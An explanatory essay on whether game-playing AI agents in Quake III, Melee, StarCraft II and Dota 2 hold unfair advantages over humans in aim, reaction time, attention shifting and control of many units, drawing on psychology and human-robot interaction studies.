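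At short range, the agents were much faster and more accurate than people. They hit on 80% of attempts, against 48% for people, and first tried to tag an opponent an average of 258 milliseconds after the opponent appeared, against 559 for people. Before a successful tag, the averages were 233 milliseconds for agents and 627 for people. These times come from games against the game's own scripted bots and cover only opponents within 1.5 map units. They include time spent turning and aiming, so they aren't pure reaction times. The strong human players weren't significantly faster than the average ones, which suggests that something other than quick shooting made them strong.

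The team measured how much accuracy contributed by randomly discarding a share of the agents' tags. Discarding four tags in ten lowers an accuracy of 80% to the human 48%. The agents then played against Bot 3, the middle of the game's five levels of scripted opponent. They won 100% of games with their normal accuracy and 90% with an accuracy of 40%, slightly below the human level. At roughly human accuracy, they still won more often than people did against the same bots.

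The paper concludes that accuracy was only one factor in the agents' performance. This seems right, but a detail in its supplement weakens the contrast with people. At roughly human accuracy, the agents won more of their games than the human players did, but their average lead in flags was about the same. The agents' other advantages made their wins against these bots more reliable, but not their margins larger.

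The team did not retrain the agents after making them less accurate, which limits what the experiment can show. The agents had learned to play while hitting four times out of five, and they presumably kept starting fights that only make sense with that accuracy. An agent that had missed half its shots from the start of training might have learned to avoid opponents and go for the flag.

Some evidence suggests that the agents' style depended on tagging. During training, each agent adjusted how much internal reward it received for various events in the game. Early on, the reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large. Later, the agents reduced it and doubled the reward for tagging an opponent. With worse aim, they might have settled on different rewards and a different way of playing.

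The paper therefore treats the impaired agents' win rates as a lower bound on what an agent with the same accuracy could achieve. A 90% win rate shows that near-human accuracy is enough to beat Bot 3 most of the time, and an agent trained with that accuracy would probably do at least as well. Some of the ten-point fall comes from the agents using tactics that no longer suited them, so it doesn't measure what exact aim is worth.

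The choice of opponent could bias the result in the other direction. The unimpaired agents already won every game, so they may have been strong enough to lose some accuracy without it showing in the results. Better opponents would take advantage of a missed shot more often. Discarding tags at random also differs from human error. People miss hard shots more often than easy ones, but the experiment was as likely to cancel an easy shot at a stationary opponent as a difficult one.

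DeepMind also had two professional games testers look for weaknesses in the agents. On one complex map that stayed the same from game to game, the testers were winning consistently after six hours. They studied the routes the agents preferred, drew maps and coordinated their attacks to avoid those routes. The agents' superior aim didn't make up for their predictability. But when the map changed every game, the testers found no reliable strategy and won only 25% of the time.

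### Reaction time in Quake III

The 2018 paper tested reaction time more crudely, by again making some of the agents' attempts to tag fail at random. Agents often had to try several times, which lengthened the average time before a successful tag. Average times of up to 375 milliseconds had no effect on the win rate against Bot 3, but at 448 milliseconds it fell to 85%.

This does not show that the agents would have done as well with human reactions. Even at 448 milliseconds they were much faster than people, who took 627. The handicap also affected only tagging, so the agents could still turn, dodge and chase the flag without extra delay. The method stopped working when the team discarded more than nine in ten attempts, a limitation noted in the paper.

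For the version published in *Science*, the team trained agents to play while seeing everything 267 milliseconds late, about the reaction time of human video game players (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019, *Capture the Flag*). Strong human players won 21% of their games against these agents, and intermediate players won 12%. People specifically looking for weaknesses won 30%.

This is better evidence than the earlier tests, because the agents played against people and had learned to play with the handicap. The delay should also have removed most of their advantage in shooting first. Adding 267 milliseconds to the 258 that the earlier agents took gives 525, close to the human 559. Agents trained with a delay may learn to anticipate, though, and so lose less than the full 267 milliseconds.

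In these games, agents and people made about the same number of tags, but the agents captured, picked up and recovered more flags. Jaderberg and colleagues conclude that the agents had no advantage in tagging. The similar tag counts support this, but the agents could still have had better aim. An agent that fired less often but more accurately could make as many tags as a person. Its accuracy might also have let it spend less time fighting and more time carrying flags.

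The delay seems to have weakened the agents. In the earlier tournament, people beat a team of two agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and then with a probability of 5%. If the later matches used similar teams, win rates of 12% and 21% are a clear improvement for the human side. Still, the delayed agents won most of their games, so they didn't need faster reactions than people to beat them. The accuracy test used undelayed agents that played against bots, so it is still unknown how agents with both human delay and human accuracy would have done against people.

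### Exact timing

Precision in time works much like precision in space. Suppose a block in a fighting game succeeds only if the player presses a button within a 50-millisecond window, which is three frames at 60 frames a second. If the player aims for the middle of the window and their timing has a standard deviation of 25 milliseconds, about 68% of presses succeed, and six in a row succeed about 10% of the time, the same odds as for the soldier 20 pixels wide.

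An agent with a constant reaction delay responds late to surprises, but if it sees an attack coming far enough ahead, it can choose its action early enough to take effect on the right frame. People also anticipate, but their hand movements vary somewhat each time.

Firoiu and colleagues trained agents of this kind for Super Smash Bros. Melee, a fast fighting game from 2001. The agents received the state of the game as data rather than as an image. This included the position and speed of both characters and which of over 300 animations each was in, such as a jump or a particular attack. Knowing exact positions is useful because a small difference in distance can decide whether an attack hits. Earlier agents with the same interface but no delay had beaten professionals.

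A delay makes the game harder because the situation may change before an agent's action takes effect. By then its character may have landed from a jump, or the opponent may have begun an attack. Firoiu and colleagues first trained ordinary agents with various delays in Melee and six Atari games. In Melee, the agents learned more slowly and scored lower as the delay grew. In the Atari games, with delays of up to 333 milliseconds, scores fell significantly in every game except Ms. Pacman, where the results were mixed.

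The solution was to have the agent predict the present. When an agent with a delay of *d* steps makes a decision, it has already chosen *d* actions that have yet to take effect. A second neural network, trained to predict how the game changes from one step to the next, starts from the latest state and works out what will follow from the oldest of these actions. It then applies the next action to that predicted state, and continues until it has used all *d*. In symbols, with *s<sub>i</sub>* for the state predicted after *i* steps, *a<sub>i</sub>* for the waiting actions in order and *P* for the prediction network, it repeats

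*s*<sub>*i*+1</sub> = *P*(*s<sub>i</sub>*, *a<sub>i</sub>*)

from *i* = 0 to *d* − 1. The result is an estimate of the situation in which the agent's next action will take effect, and the agent chooses that action accordingly. Human perception may work in a similar way. Experiments with optical illusions suggest that people see a moving object where it is about to be, which would help to explain how they can return a tennis serve.

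Firoiu and colleagues tested the agents against Professor Pro, the top player in Britain and 41st in the world. With a delay of six steps, or about 208 milliseconds, the predicting agent won three games and lost five. With seven steps, or about 242 milliseconds, it won two and lost five. An agent with a six-step delay and no prediction lost all six of its games, although it had trained for seven days and its predicting counterpart for only three.

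Fourteen games at the shorter delay are too few to show that prediction made the difference, since agents of equal strength could easily win three games out of eight and none out of six. An experiment that trained agents with the same delay against one another gives better evidence. The agent that predicted all the way to the present beat both the one that predicted only halfway and the one that didn't predict at all by a wide margin.

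Against the game's built-in opponent, however, the predicting agents did slightly worse than the others. Firoiu and colleagues explain that this opponent is mostly deterministic and easy to exploit, so a simpler agent that trains faster can do better against it. This is a reason for caution about the Quake III accuracy results, which also came from games against scripted bots. A handicap or improvement that hardly matters against such bots can matter a great deal against a strong opponent.

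The experiments also show that retraining an agent with a handicap isn't enough to measure how much the handicap hurts its play. All of these agents learned to play with their delay, but the ones that could predict coped with it much better. A poor result under a human-like delay may mean that the agent depended on fast reactions, or only that its designers gave it no good way to compensate.

The match against Professor Pro suggests that fast reactions were worth a lot in Melee, because agents that could beat professionals without a delay became slightly weaker than one professional with it. It also shows that exact information and exact inputs weren't enough to win. But it doesn't show how much that exactness contributed to the five games the predicting agents won. To find out, one could keep the average delay the same but vary it randomly between actions, as it varies in people. This would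 probably hurt the agent, because its inputs would no longer take effect exactly when it intended and it would no longer know how many steps ahead to predict. Firoiu and colleagues mention variable delays as a problem for robots on unreliable networks, and expect that a model that can handle them in real time will be difficult to build.

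## What does it cost to shift attention, and do agents pay it?

Before exact aim can help, a player has to notice that a command is needed and choose one. People do this more slowly when several things happen at once. Psychologists have measured these delays, mostly in tasks far simpler than a game, and their measurements help show what a speed limit on an agent leaves out.

### Two responses close together

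In a typical experiment, a person responds as fast as possible to two signals in quick succession, for instance by pressing a key to show whether a tone was high or low and then naming a letter on a screen. The experimenter varies the interval between the signals. *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (Pashler, 1994) reviews many such studies. The first response often takes about as long as ever, but the second slows down as the interval shrinks. At short intervals, it slows by nearly one millisecond for each millisecond cut from the interval. This delay, called the psychological refractory period, amounts to several hundred milliseconds, according to *Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks in Dual-Task Performance*.

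Pashler compares the mind to a bank with one teller. A customer can fill in a deposit slip while the teller serves someone else, but then has to wait. Similarly, people can perceive a second signal while they deal with the first, but they can choose only one response at a time.

Experimenters tested this by making one stage of a task longer and checking whether the other task slowed down too. When people had to answer the first signal with three keypresses instead of one, they took 489 milliseconds longer to finish, but their second response came only 64 milliseconds later, so hand movement was not the main bottleneck. People searching a briefly shown display for a green T were almost as accurate when they had to respond to a tone at the same time, so vision was not the main bottleneck either. But when an experimenter shuffled which key went with which shape, making the second response harder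 to choose, that response took about 60 milliseconds longer at every interval between the signals. If people had been able to start choosing it while they waited, the added delay would have been smaller at short intervals.

Suppose a person playing StarCraft II needs 100 milliseconds to see an event, 150 to choose a response and 100 to make it, for a total of 350. Suppose also that an agent has a constant reaction delay of 350 milliseconds but can act on every game update, about once every 45 milliseconds.

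| Events at the same moment | Person's last response | Agent's last response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 ms | 350 ms |
| 2 | 500 ms | 395 ms |
| 5 | 950 ms | about 530 ms |

The person and the agent respond equally fast to a single event, so a test of simple reaction time would show no difference. With five events, the person finishes more than 400 milliseconds after the agent. A cap of 22 actions in five seconds doesn't remove this advantage, because the agent has used only five.

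Expert players may have shorter delays than those measured in the laboratory. Pashler limits his conclusions to tasks that people have practised a modest amount, while StarCraft professionals practise for six to nine hours a day. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* explains that researchers disagree about whether people are unable to choose two responses at once or merely prefer not to. Pashler tried to settle this by asking people to give both tasks equal priority. Some produced the two responses together as a pair, but most still finished one before the other, which suggests that people are unable to choose both at once.

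### Changing from one task to another

People also lose time when they change tasks, even if nothing else is going on. In *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks* (1995), Rogers and Monsell showed people a letter and a digit side by side. People classified the digit as odd or even for two trials, then the letter as a consonant or vowel for two trials, and kept alternating. They knew when the task would change, but their first response after each change was still slower. A pause of up to 0.6 seconds before the next pair reduced this delay. A large delay remained even with 1.2 seconds to prepare, but only on the first trial of the new task. Rogers and Monsell concluded that people can't finish preparing until they see something that calls for the new task.

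Monsell's later review, *Task switching* (2003), adds that people usually make more mistakes after a switch. The delay varies with the tasks. In one experiment that *Does preparation generate the cost of task switching?* cites, the delay was 78 milliseconds after a short preparation and 53 after a long one. Pashler describes a much older study in which each switch delayed people by hundreds of milliseconds because both tasks used the same stimuli, as when someone alternates between reading a number aloud and adding six to it.

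A StarCraft player who turns from steering soldiers to training workers makes this kind of switch, often without warning. A single loss of 50 or 80 milliseconds matters little, but players change tasks throughout a game.

### Following several moving objects

Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, measured how many objects people can follow at once. Seven students watched ten identical white crosses on a screen. At the start of each trial, one to five of the crosses flashed to show that they were targets. Then all ten moved at random for 7 to 15 seconds while the students kept their eyes on a square in the centre. When a cross briefly turned into a solid square, the students had to press a key if it was one of the targets. Since the crosses looked the same, the students could only tell by having followed the targets from the start.

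With five targets, the students still responded correctly 85.6% of the time. This agrees fairly well with the limit of about four objects that people often quote from this line of research. The students rarely pressed the key for a cross that wasn't a target, so they weren't guessing much, and we would expect someone who tracked a little over four of the five targets to catch about that share of the changes.

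In a second experiment, the students were 87% accurate. Pylyshyn and Storm estimated that someone who checked the targets one by one would be only about 40% accurate, and they concluded that people follow several objects in parallel. Later researchers have argued that attention might move fast enough for checking one by one to work. Either way, the students had to know only which crosses were targets, while a player in a battle also wants to know how badly each soldier is hurt and what it is doing.

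### What players' replays show

In *Video Game Telemetry as a Critical Tool*, Thompson, Blair and colleagues (2013) looked for such costs in StarCraft II itself. Their SkillCraft study used one replay from each of 3,360 players. Most were volunteers from six leagues of the online ladder, from Bronze to Masters, and 55 were professionals whose tournament games were public.

A replay records where the player's camera is but not where the player's eyes are. The team therefore treated camera movements rather like eye movements. If the view stayed in roughly the same place for at least about 230 milliseconds, they counted it as one look. If the player also gave a command during that look, they called it a perception-action cycle. These cycles took up about 87% of playing time.

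Players averaged 18.4 cycles a minute, with 5.3 actions in each. They took an average of 720 milliseconds to act after arriving at a new place. Multiplying this delay by the number of cycles gives about 13 seconds a minute, or over a fifth of the game, when the player has arrived somewhere but not yet acted.

The 720 milliseconds are best read as the total time a player takes to go somewhere new and do something there. Besides shifting attention, the player has to choose a command and move the mouse. At ordinary mouse speeds, aiming at a small soldier 400 pixels away can take about 0.8 seconds by itself.

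Better players lose less time when they shift attention. Bronze players typically spent five seconds on a cycle and took just over four actions in it. Professionals took about half as long, but the number of actions per cycle changed little with skill. The delay before the first action was one of the two best predictors of a player's league in four of the team's five comparisons between leagues. Between Diamond players and professionals, APM and hotkey use were better predictors. *Robustness of performance during domain change in an esport* also describes the delay as a robust predictor of skill.

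The study compared different people at one point in time, so it can't show that practice shortened anyone's delay. But one result hints that practice makes switching easier. The rate at which players trained new workers helped to distinguish the lower leagues from one another, but not Diamond players from professionals. Thompson and colleagues suggest that by Diamond level, players train workers almost automatically and have more attention left for fighting.

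### What an agent does instead

At each step, AlphaStar's network processed every entry in its list of units, so it could take in the health of a worker at the edge of a battle and of the strongest soldier in the middle in the same pass. An agent that receives unit identifiers doesn't have to follow units around the screen to tell them apart. Its next command takes the same amount of computation whether it goes to the same soldier or to a base across the map, so the agent loses no time when it leaves a task or comes back to it.

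A position that a program stores as a number doesn't fade from memory. But many agents carry information forward in a learned summary that the network rewrites at every step, and details can disappear from it. Agents also overlook things, as TLO noticed in AlphaStar's play. These lapses depend on what the network has learned, not on the interface, and further training could remove them.

After each action, AlphaStar chose how long to wait before acting again, and it couldn't respond to new events until the wait ended. This worked something like a refractory period, but the wait didn't have to be longer when the agent shifted to another part of the map or when five things needed a decision instead of one.

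### What a camera view reproduces

*AI and Wargaming* (2020) likens StarCraft II's camera to the limited attention of a commander who has to decide quickly. An agent with a camera view must choose where to look and, as Korzekwa points out, remember what is happening elsewhere. This is hard to learn, and *Two-Bridge* (2026), a StarCraft II benchmark, avoids it by locking the camera onto the agent's own units, so that the agent can learn what to do without also learning where to look.

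But moving a camera uses up some of an agent's limited actions, while people mostly lose time when they shift attention. If an agent with AlphaStar's cap moved its camera 18 times a minute, like the average SkillCraft player, it would use 7% of its 264 actions per minute. The human player spends over a fifth of each minute between arriving at a new view and acting there. The agent could probably spare the actions, since halving AlphaStar's cap hardly affected its rating against other agents.

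When the agent jumps to a battle between dozens of soldiers, it has the exact state of every soldier inside its window from the first observation. A person making the same jump needs a moment to see who is winning, and then follows a few soldiers closely. A smaller window would hide more of the map, but it wouldn't change how the agent or a person takes in what is inside it.

### Sharp vision only near a gaze point

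A closer imitation of human sight would give the agent a gaze point inside the window, with sharp vision only around that point. Several Atari agents have worked roughly like this. The agent in *Learning Actions and Control of Focus of Attention with a Log-Polar-like Sensor* (2023) has separate visual actions that move its centre of attention while it plays, mainly so that the network processes fewer irrelevant pixels. *An Approach to Partial Observability in Games* (2021) used limited views to study how agents learn where to look.

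Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues (2026) designed the agent in *CR-Eyes* to imitate people. It sees one small patch of the screen at a time, in any of 25 positions, and remembers only the last four patches. At each step it chooses both a game action and a place to look. Moving the patch takes as long as a standard model predicts a human eye movement would, so longer movements take more time. The table compares the agent's scores with those of DQN, a well-known agent that sees the whole screen.

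| Game | Non-expert people | Agent with gaze point | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 620 | 495 | 6,012 |
| H.E.R.O. | 6,087 | 5,112 | 19,950 |
| Seaquest | 156 | 20 | 5,286 |

In two of the three games, the limited agent scored nearly as well as a non-expert, but it didn't look at the game as people do. In one scene from Asterix, its character was in the top left corner while its gaze rested on an empty area further right, and it regularly missed approaching enemies. A second test, in which both people and the agent could pause the game to look around, is another reason for caution about the similar scores. People scored 135,000 at Asterix, compared with 619 for the agent. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that the agent failed to combine what it saw in successive glances. The gap between this agent and DQN doesn't isolate the effect of the gaze point, because the two agents differed in other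 ways too.

Lorenz and colleagues also suggest that the agent's lack of peripheral vision hurt its performance. Krauss and Yairi (2026), in *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making*, provide evidence for this. They used eye-tracking recordings of people playing 20 Atari games to train networks to predict each action from the screen image. Some networks received the whole image, and others only the part within about six degrees of the player's gaze. Removing the rest of the image eliminated between 35% and 44% of the networks' advantage over always guessing the most common action.

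The effect varied with the situation. In about a third of the moments, the area around the gaze was almost enough to predict what the player would do. In just under a quarter, predictions were right about 85% of the time with the full picture and less than 40% without the periphery.

These figures probably overstate how much people see from the corner of the eye. As Krauss and Yairi acknowledge, a player may have looked at an enemy a second earlier and remembered it, while the network could detect it only in the outer part of the picture. The networks also received the periphery as sharply as the centre, which people don't. Still, an agent that sees nothing outside a small patch is very likely more restricted than a person. A fairer design would blur the surroundings but leave large shapes and movement visible.

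Work on robots suggests that such a blur can hurt or help. In *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a robot model succeeded at 78.5% of its tasks when it saw sharply only near the gaze point, and at 85.9% with a uniformly sharp picture. The robot in *Eye, Robot* (2025) did better with sharp central vision. It ignored a distracting cup that confused the version with uniform vision, and could follow a toy bear about five times as far away. Both versions had the same amount of visual input, but the one with sharp central vision used more of it for the object that mattered. A designer would therefore have to train an agent with and without the blur to find out whether a gaze point handicaps it.

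A gaze point doesn't guarantee human habits of looking, either. *FoAViS* (2026), a vision system that learns where to look while learning to recognise what it sees, developed some of these habits on its own, such as tending not to look straight back at a place it had just viewed. Its gaze differed clearly from a person's in other respects.

In StarCraft, an agent with a gaze point would have to choose between watching the front of its army and looking for wounded soldiers at the back. It could no longer rescue each one at the last moment, and might do better to give simpler orders to larger groups.

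### A chance of missing events

An interface could also hide some events from the agent at random, to imitate a person who is looking at the right part of the map but fails to notice something. Suppose the interface hides an enemy with a probability of 30% and makes a new random choice at every update. The chance that the enemy stays hidden for four updates is 0.3<sup>4</sup>, or less than 1%, so the agent would almost always see it within a fifth of a second. To produce real oversights, the interface would have to choose once per event and keep the enemy hidden until the agent looked more closely or enough time had passed.

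The probability of an oversight should also depend on how busy the agent is. Pylyshyn and Storm's students missed about 14% of the changes with five targets but far fewer with one. Such a rule would give an agent reason to check on its bases regularly and avoid fighting in several places at once, and its opponents could gain by distracting it. A fixed rate of oversights would make the agent careless even when nothing else was happening.

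### A lockout after each shift

The game could make shifting attention take time by ignoring the agent's commands for a moment after each shift. The SkillCraft average of 720 milliseconds is a starting point, but it already includes reaction time, so the lockout should add only about 420 milliseconds for an agent with a 300-millisecond reaction delay. At 18 shifts a minute, the agent would lose nearly eight seconds of every minute. It would probably shift less often and finish what it was doing in one place before moving to another. A raid on a distant base would also take time away from controlling its army, as it does for a person.

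An agent could get around a careless version of this rule. AlphaStar could command its own units outside its camera view, so if camera movements had triggered the lockout, it would have learned not to move the camera. The rule would have to apply whenever one command lands far from the last, whether or not the camera moves. The agent could also use the lockout to study the new scene and then issue several well-prepared commands at once. The interface could prevent this by revealing the details of the new location gradually.

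Even then, the agent could switch without delay between tasks in the same place, such as fighting and training workers. A designer could add a shorter pause of 50 to 80 milliseconds for these switches, in line with the smaller laboratory figures. The designer would then have to list which commands belong to the same task, and the SkillCraft data suggest that the right list depends on the player. Training workers seems to be a separate task for a beginner but may take a professional almost no thought.

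## What does an agent gain by commanding many units at once?

With parallel control, an agent doesn't have to switch between units. This matters most in battles, where soldiers next to each other often need different orders.

Focus fire is a basic battle technique in which several units attack one enemy until it dies, then move on to the next. It works because a wounded unit usually shoots as hard as a healthy one, so killing one enemy reduces the return fire more than wounding two. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, add that the attackers should avoid overkill, or dealing an enemy more damage than it takes to kill it.

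### Ten shooters against ten

Suppose ten shooters, each dealing 10 damage per volley, face ten enemies with 45 hit points each. Both sides fire at the same time and, for simplicity, no shooter dies. We can measure the return fire by adding up the number of enemies that fire in each volley.

If the shooters form two groups of five and each group fires at its own target, they kill two enemies per volley, and the enemy fires 10 + 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 30 shots. No plan can do better, because every kill takes five hits and the shooters have only ten per volley. If all ten shoot at one enemy, they deal 100 damage to a target that needed 45, so they kill only one enemy per volley and face 55 shots. If each shooter takes a different enemy, they waste no more damage than the two groups do, but every enemy keeps shooting until they all die in the fifth volley, after firing 50 shots.

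| Plan | Return fire | Selections | Attack orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten on one target | 55 | 1 | 10 |
| Two groups of five | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| One target each | 50 | 10 | 10 |

The table shows how many inputs a person needs when they select each group again for every volley. An agent with AlphaStar's interface specifies the units in the order itself, so each plan takes ten actions. If the shooters fire once a second, the best plan takes five seconds. AlphaStar's cap allows 22 actions in that time, 12 more than the plan needs.

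For a person, the best plan takes 20 actions in five seconds, or 240 APM, which is within the range professionals reach in combat. But ten of those actions are clicks on small targets. At an ordinary mouse throughput of 4.3 bits a second, clicking on enemies 20 pixels wide and 100 pixels apart takes about 0.6 seconds each, so the ten clicks alone take six seconds. The player could select each group only once by queueing five targets for it, but would still have to make all ten clicks, and a group will chase a queued target that runs away. Sending every unit at one target takes only one click a second, so an ordinary player might reasonably choose this plan, although it draws 83% more return fire.

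Losses would make the best plan even harder. If one shooter dies, its group deals only 40 damage and leaves its target alive with 5 hit points. In the next volley, one shooter should finish that enemy while five of the others attack an undamaged one, so the player needs new groups. An agent can recalculate the groups after every volley.

The value of parallel control also depends on the enemy. Against soldiers with 100 hit points, ten shooters firing at one target would waste no damage. They would face 55 shots, compared with 60 if they split into two groups of five, so the plan that needs the fewest inputs would also be the best.

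### Retreats, splits and several fronts

Pulling back damaged units uses the same fact about wounded soldiers for defense. A soldier with 45 hit points survives four hits of 10 and dies at the fifth. If ten such soldiers take 40 hits between them and each withdraws after its fourth, all of them live. If they stand still while the enemy concentrates its fire, eight die. A soldier that has withdrawn doesn't shoot, so the technique works best for units that can escape and return quickly, such as the teleporting Stalkers that AlphaStar used against MaNa. Each soldier needs a separate order, and its timing depends on the enemy.

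Some weapons damage everything within an area, so players defend against them by spreading their units out. To separate 16 bunched soldiers completely, a person has to select and move 15 of them one at a time, which takes 30 actions, or six seconds at 300 APM. A person in a hurry might stop after three splits, leaving four groups of four, so that a blast hits four soldiers. An agent that can specify the unit within each order needs 15 actions, and one with full parallel control needs only one.

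These techniques change which armies are worth building. Exact control helps fragile long-range soldiers a great deal and sturdy close-range ones less. A crowd of cheap soldiers may be a good choice against area weapons if its commander can spread it out in time, but is a poor one if not.

Parallel control also makes it easier to fight in several places. Korzekwa writes that AlphaStar, when it could see the whole map, used simultaneous control of distant units to great effect against MaNa. Such an agent can attack two bases at once with few extra actions, and it also benefits because a human defender has to keep moving between them. At the SkillCraft average of 720 milliseconds per shift, a defender who goes back and forth five times loses over seven seconds.

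### How many units can one person handle?

Researchers in human-robot interaction have studied a similar problem, that of one person directing several robots. They call the number of robots that a person can operate at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, base it on two quantities. A robot's neglect time, *NT*, is how long it works acceptably without attention. The interaction effort, *IE*, is roughly the time a person must then spend on it. The fan-out is

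*FO* = (*IE* + *NT*)/*IE* = 1 + *NT*/*IE*

A robot that needs five seconds of attention and then works alone for 20 seconds takes up a fifth of a person's time, so one person can run five of them.

Before giving a robot a command, a person has to decide which robot needs help, work out what is happening to it, and plan what it should do. Olsen and Goodrich think that working out the new situation is probably what most limits fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once, however capable the robots are.

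We can separate this switching cost from the rest. If each unit needs *s* seconds of handling and each switch costs *c* seconds, a person who attends to *N* units in turn comes back to each one every

*N*(*s* + *c*) seconds

A person commanding *N* units in turn leaves each one alone while attending to the other *N* − 1. If a unit can go without attention for a neglect time of *NT* seconds, and each unit takes *s* seconds to switch to and *c* seconds to command, the person can handle at most 1 + *NT*/(*s* + *c*) units. This is the fan-out formula with switching counted as part of the interaction.

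Suppose a StarCraft player needs 0.2 seconds to command a soldier and 0.4 seconds to switch to the next. At one selection and one order per soldier, the player makes 200 actions per minute (APM) and returns to each of ten soldiers every six seconds. If a soldier under fire can be left alone for only two seconds, the player can look after four. An agent with no switching delay that spreads AlphaStar's 22 actions per five seconds evenly, one soldier at a time, returns to each of ten soldiers every 2.3 seconds and can look after nine. If one action can carry orders for the whole army, the agent returns to every soldier with every action, however large the army is.

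The formula overestimates the human player's performance in a large battle because *c* grows with *N*. The more units there are, the longer it takes to find the one that most needs help.

### What people managed in experiments

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* measured how many simulated robots people could keep busy. Groups of eight people raced to find ten targets in a maze, with prizes for the fastest. Each had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the fan-out was the average number in motion. The simplest robots headed straight for their goal and stopped at any obstacle. Others bounced off obstacles, and the most advanced planned a route around nearby ones.

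| Robot | Many obstacles | Fewer obstacles | Many obstacles, smaller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounces | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plans | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

The robots' abilities explain most of this variation. When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simplest robots, the robots ran into obstacles sooner and the fan-out fell from 2.54 to 0.89, which means people could not keep even one robot moving all the time.

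StarCraft units vary in the same way. A worker gathers resources for minutes without attention, so a person can run dozens. Soldiers left alone shoot back when attacked, and a soldier ordered to attack finds its own way into range. But they don't avoid overkill or retreat when hurt, so their neglect time is short when a player wants detailed control in battle. The figures for fast, simple robots are the closest guide to that case, but only a rough one, because the people in these experiments had practised for minutes or hours rather than years.

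The maze did not fit on the smaller display, so people had to scroll. Their interaction effort, calculated from how long the robots stayed active and how many were in motion, rose by 25% to 46%. A camera view therefore seems to reduce how many units a person can control, as well as how much of the map they see.

People cope with too many robots by neglecting some of them. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005), 24 people each guided three robots to a series of goals. In the most complex mazes, teams that relied on simple robots finished much sooner than the fan-out model predicted. People had stationed the robots in different regions and ignored any robot with no goal nearby. The model assumed that each robot had its own job, but in this experiment any robot could collect any goal. StarCraft players may save attention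 in a similar way when they leave a few defenders at a base.

More often, the simple models overestimate how many robots people can run, as *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found for the two most common ones. The paper distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and fan-out falls further below that limit as the operator's estimate gets worse. An agent playing StarCraft can also misjudge how long a unit can work alone, but the mistake does little harm if the agent can check every unit at every step.

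### A controller for every unit

Programmers wrote scripts to control StarCraft units individually long before AlphaStar. Such a script can be simple. At each update, it applies the same few rules to every unit: retreat if badly hurt, step back if an enemy is too close, otherwise shoot at something in range. Korzekwa notes that simple StarCraft II bots have for years controlled dozens of units individually in ways no person can match, but that they can't beat a highly skilled player. Parallel control wins battles, but winning a match also requires building the right army and bringing it to the right place.

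Even in battle, the benefit of parallel control depends on the rules an agent uses to command its units. Samvelyan and colleagues tested a script that sends the whole team at the nearest enemy until it dies, then at the next nearest. The script did relatively poorly across their 14 battles, although it ignored the limits on what each unit could see. It had parallel control but used it to give every unit the same order.

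The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, which consists of these battles, gives each unit its own controller. A controller sees only what lies within a fixed distance of its unit. It can move the unit in one of four directions, attack an enemy in range by giving its identifier, or stop. Samvelyan and colleagues switched off the units' automatic return fire, so the controllers had to learn to shoot back. The game's built-in scripts control the opposing army.

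Several of the battles are hard or impossible to win by standing and shooting. In one, three Stalkers face five Zealots, close-combat soldiers that are strong against them. The Stalkers can win only by kiting, which means making the enemy chase them while staying far enough away to take little or no damage. In another, six Zealots have to block a narrow passage against 24 Zerglings.

Controlling every unit separately doesn't by itself produce teamwork, because coordination is a separate skill that the agents have to learn. With the simplest method, in which each controller learned as if it were alone, the teams did badly in four of the five easiest battles. The best method, QMIX, won over 95% of the time in all five. During training, it combines the controllers' estimates of how good their own actions are into one estimate for the whole team. Even QMIX made real progress in only two of the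 five hardest battles. These results date from 2019 and are weak evidence of what agents can learn now.

The challenge also shows how an action count can mislead. Suppose each unit's controller acts 180 times a minute, like an intermediate player. In the largest battle between Marines, the learning side has 27 Marines, so its army could receive 4,860 orders a minute. The rate is 180 APM if each Marine counts as a separate player, but 4,860 if the whole army counts as one.

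### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, an army is a team of five players, each controlling one powerful character called a hero. Two teams compete to destroy a building in each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, an agent that plays as a whole team. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That figure counts as wins the 3,140 games that people abandoned, but the win rate is still 99% without them.

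StarCraft-style control of many units at once played almost no part in OpenAI Five's Dota 2 games. OpenAI removed the items that let a player temporarily control several units, because supporting them would have added technical complexity. Berner and colleagues regard reaction time as the main measure of dexterity in Dota 2, whereas in StarCraft it is actions per minute. OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 for a typical person responding to something they see. Its reaction time, unlike a person's, didn't depend on the state of the game.

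Five copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes. Each copy had its own memory and an extra input indicating which hero it was playing. The copies received nearly identical observations because teammates in Dota 2 share what they can see. Every four game frames, or 133 milliseconds, each copy received all of the about 16,000 values that described the visible game. A person has to click around the map to find the same information. Berner and colleagues acknowledge this difference but don't believe it significantly biases the comparison with people.

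Others disagreed in response to matches played in 2018. Canaan and colleagues quote a complaint in the technology magazine Motherboard that the agent "plays like an entire team with programmable mice and telepathy". They also cite the AI researcher Mike Cook, who was positive about the project overall. He pointed out that a reaction time of 200 milliseconds was in theory comparable to a person's, but that the agents interrupted spells and combined powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people.

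The objection behind the word "telepathy" is a good one, though the word exaggerates. Suppose an enemy hero steps into the open and two teammates could each stun it. Two people may both use their stun and waste one, or both wait for the other, unless they have agreed on a rule or have time to speak. Two copies of one network see the event at the same moment and have played together throughout training, so they can learn a convention, such as leaving the stun to the nearer hero. They can't predict each other perfectly, because their memories differ and the network chooses its actions partly at random, but if they clash, both observe it within a step or two.

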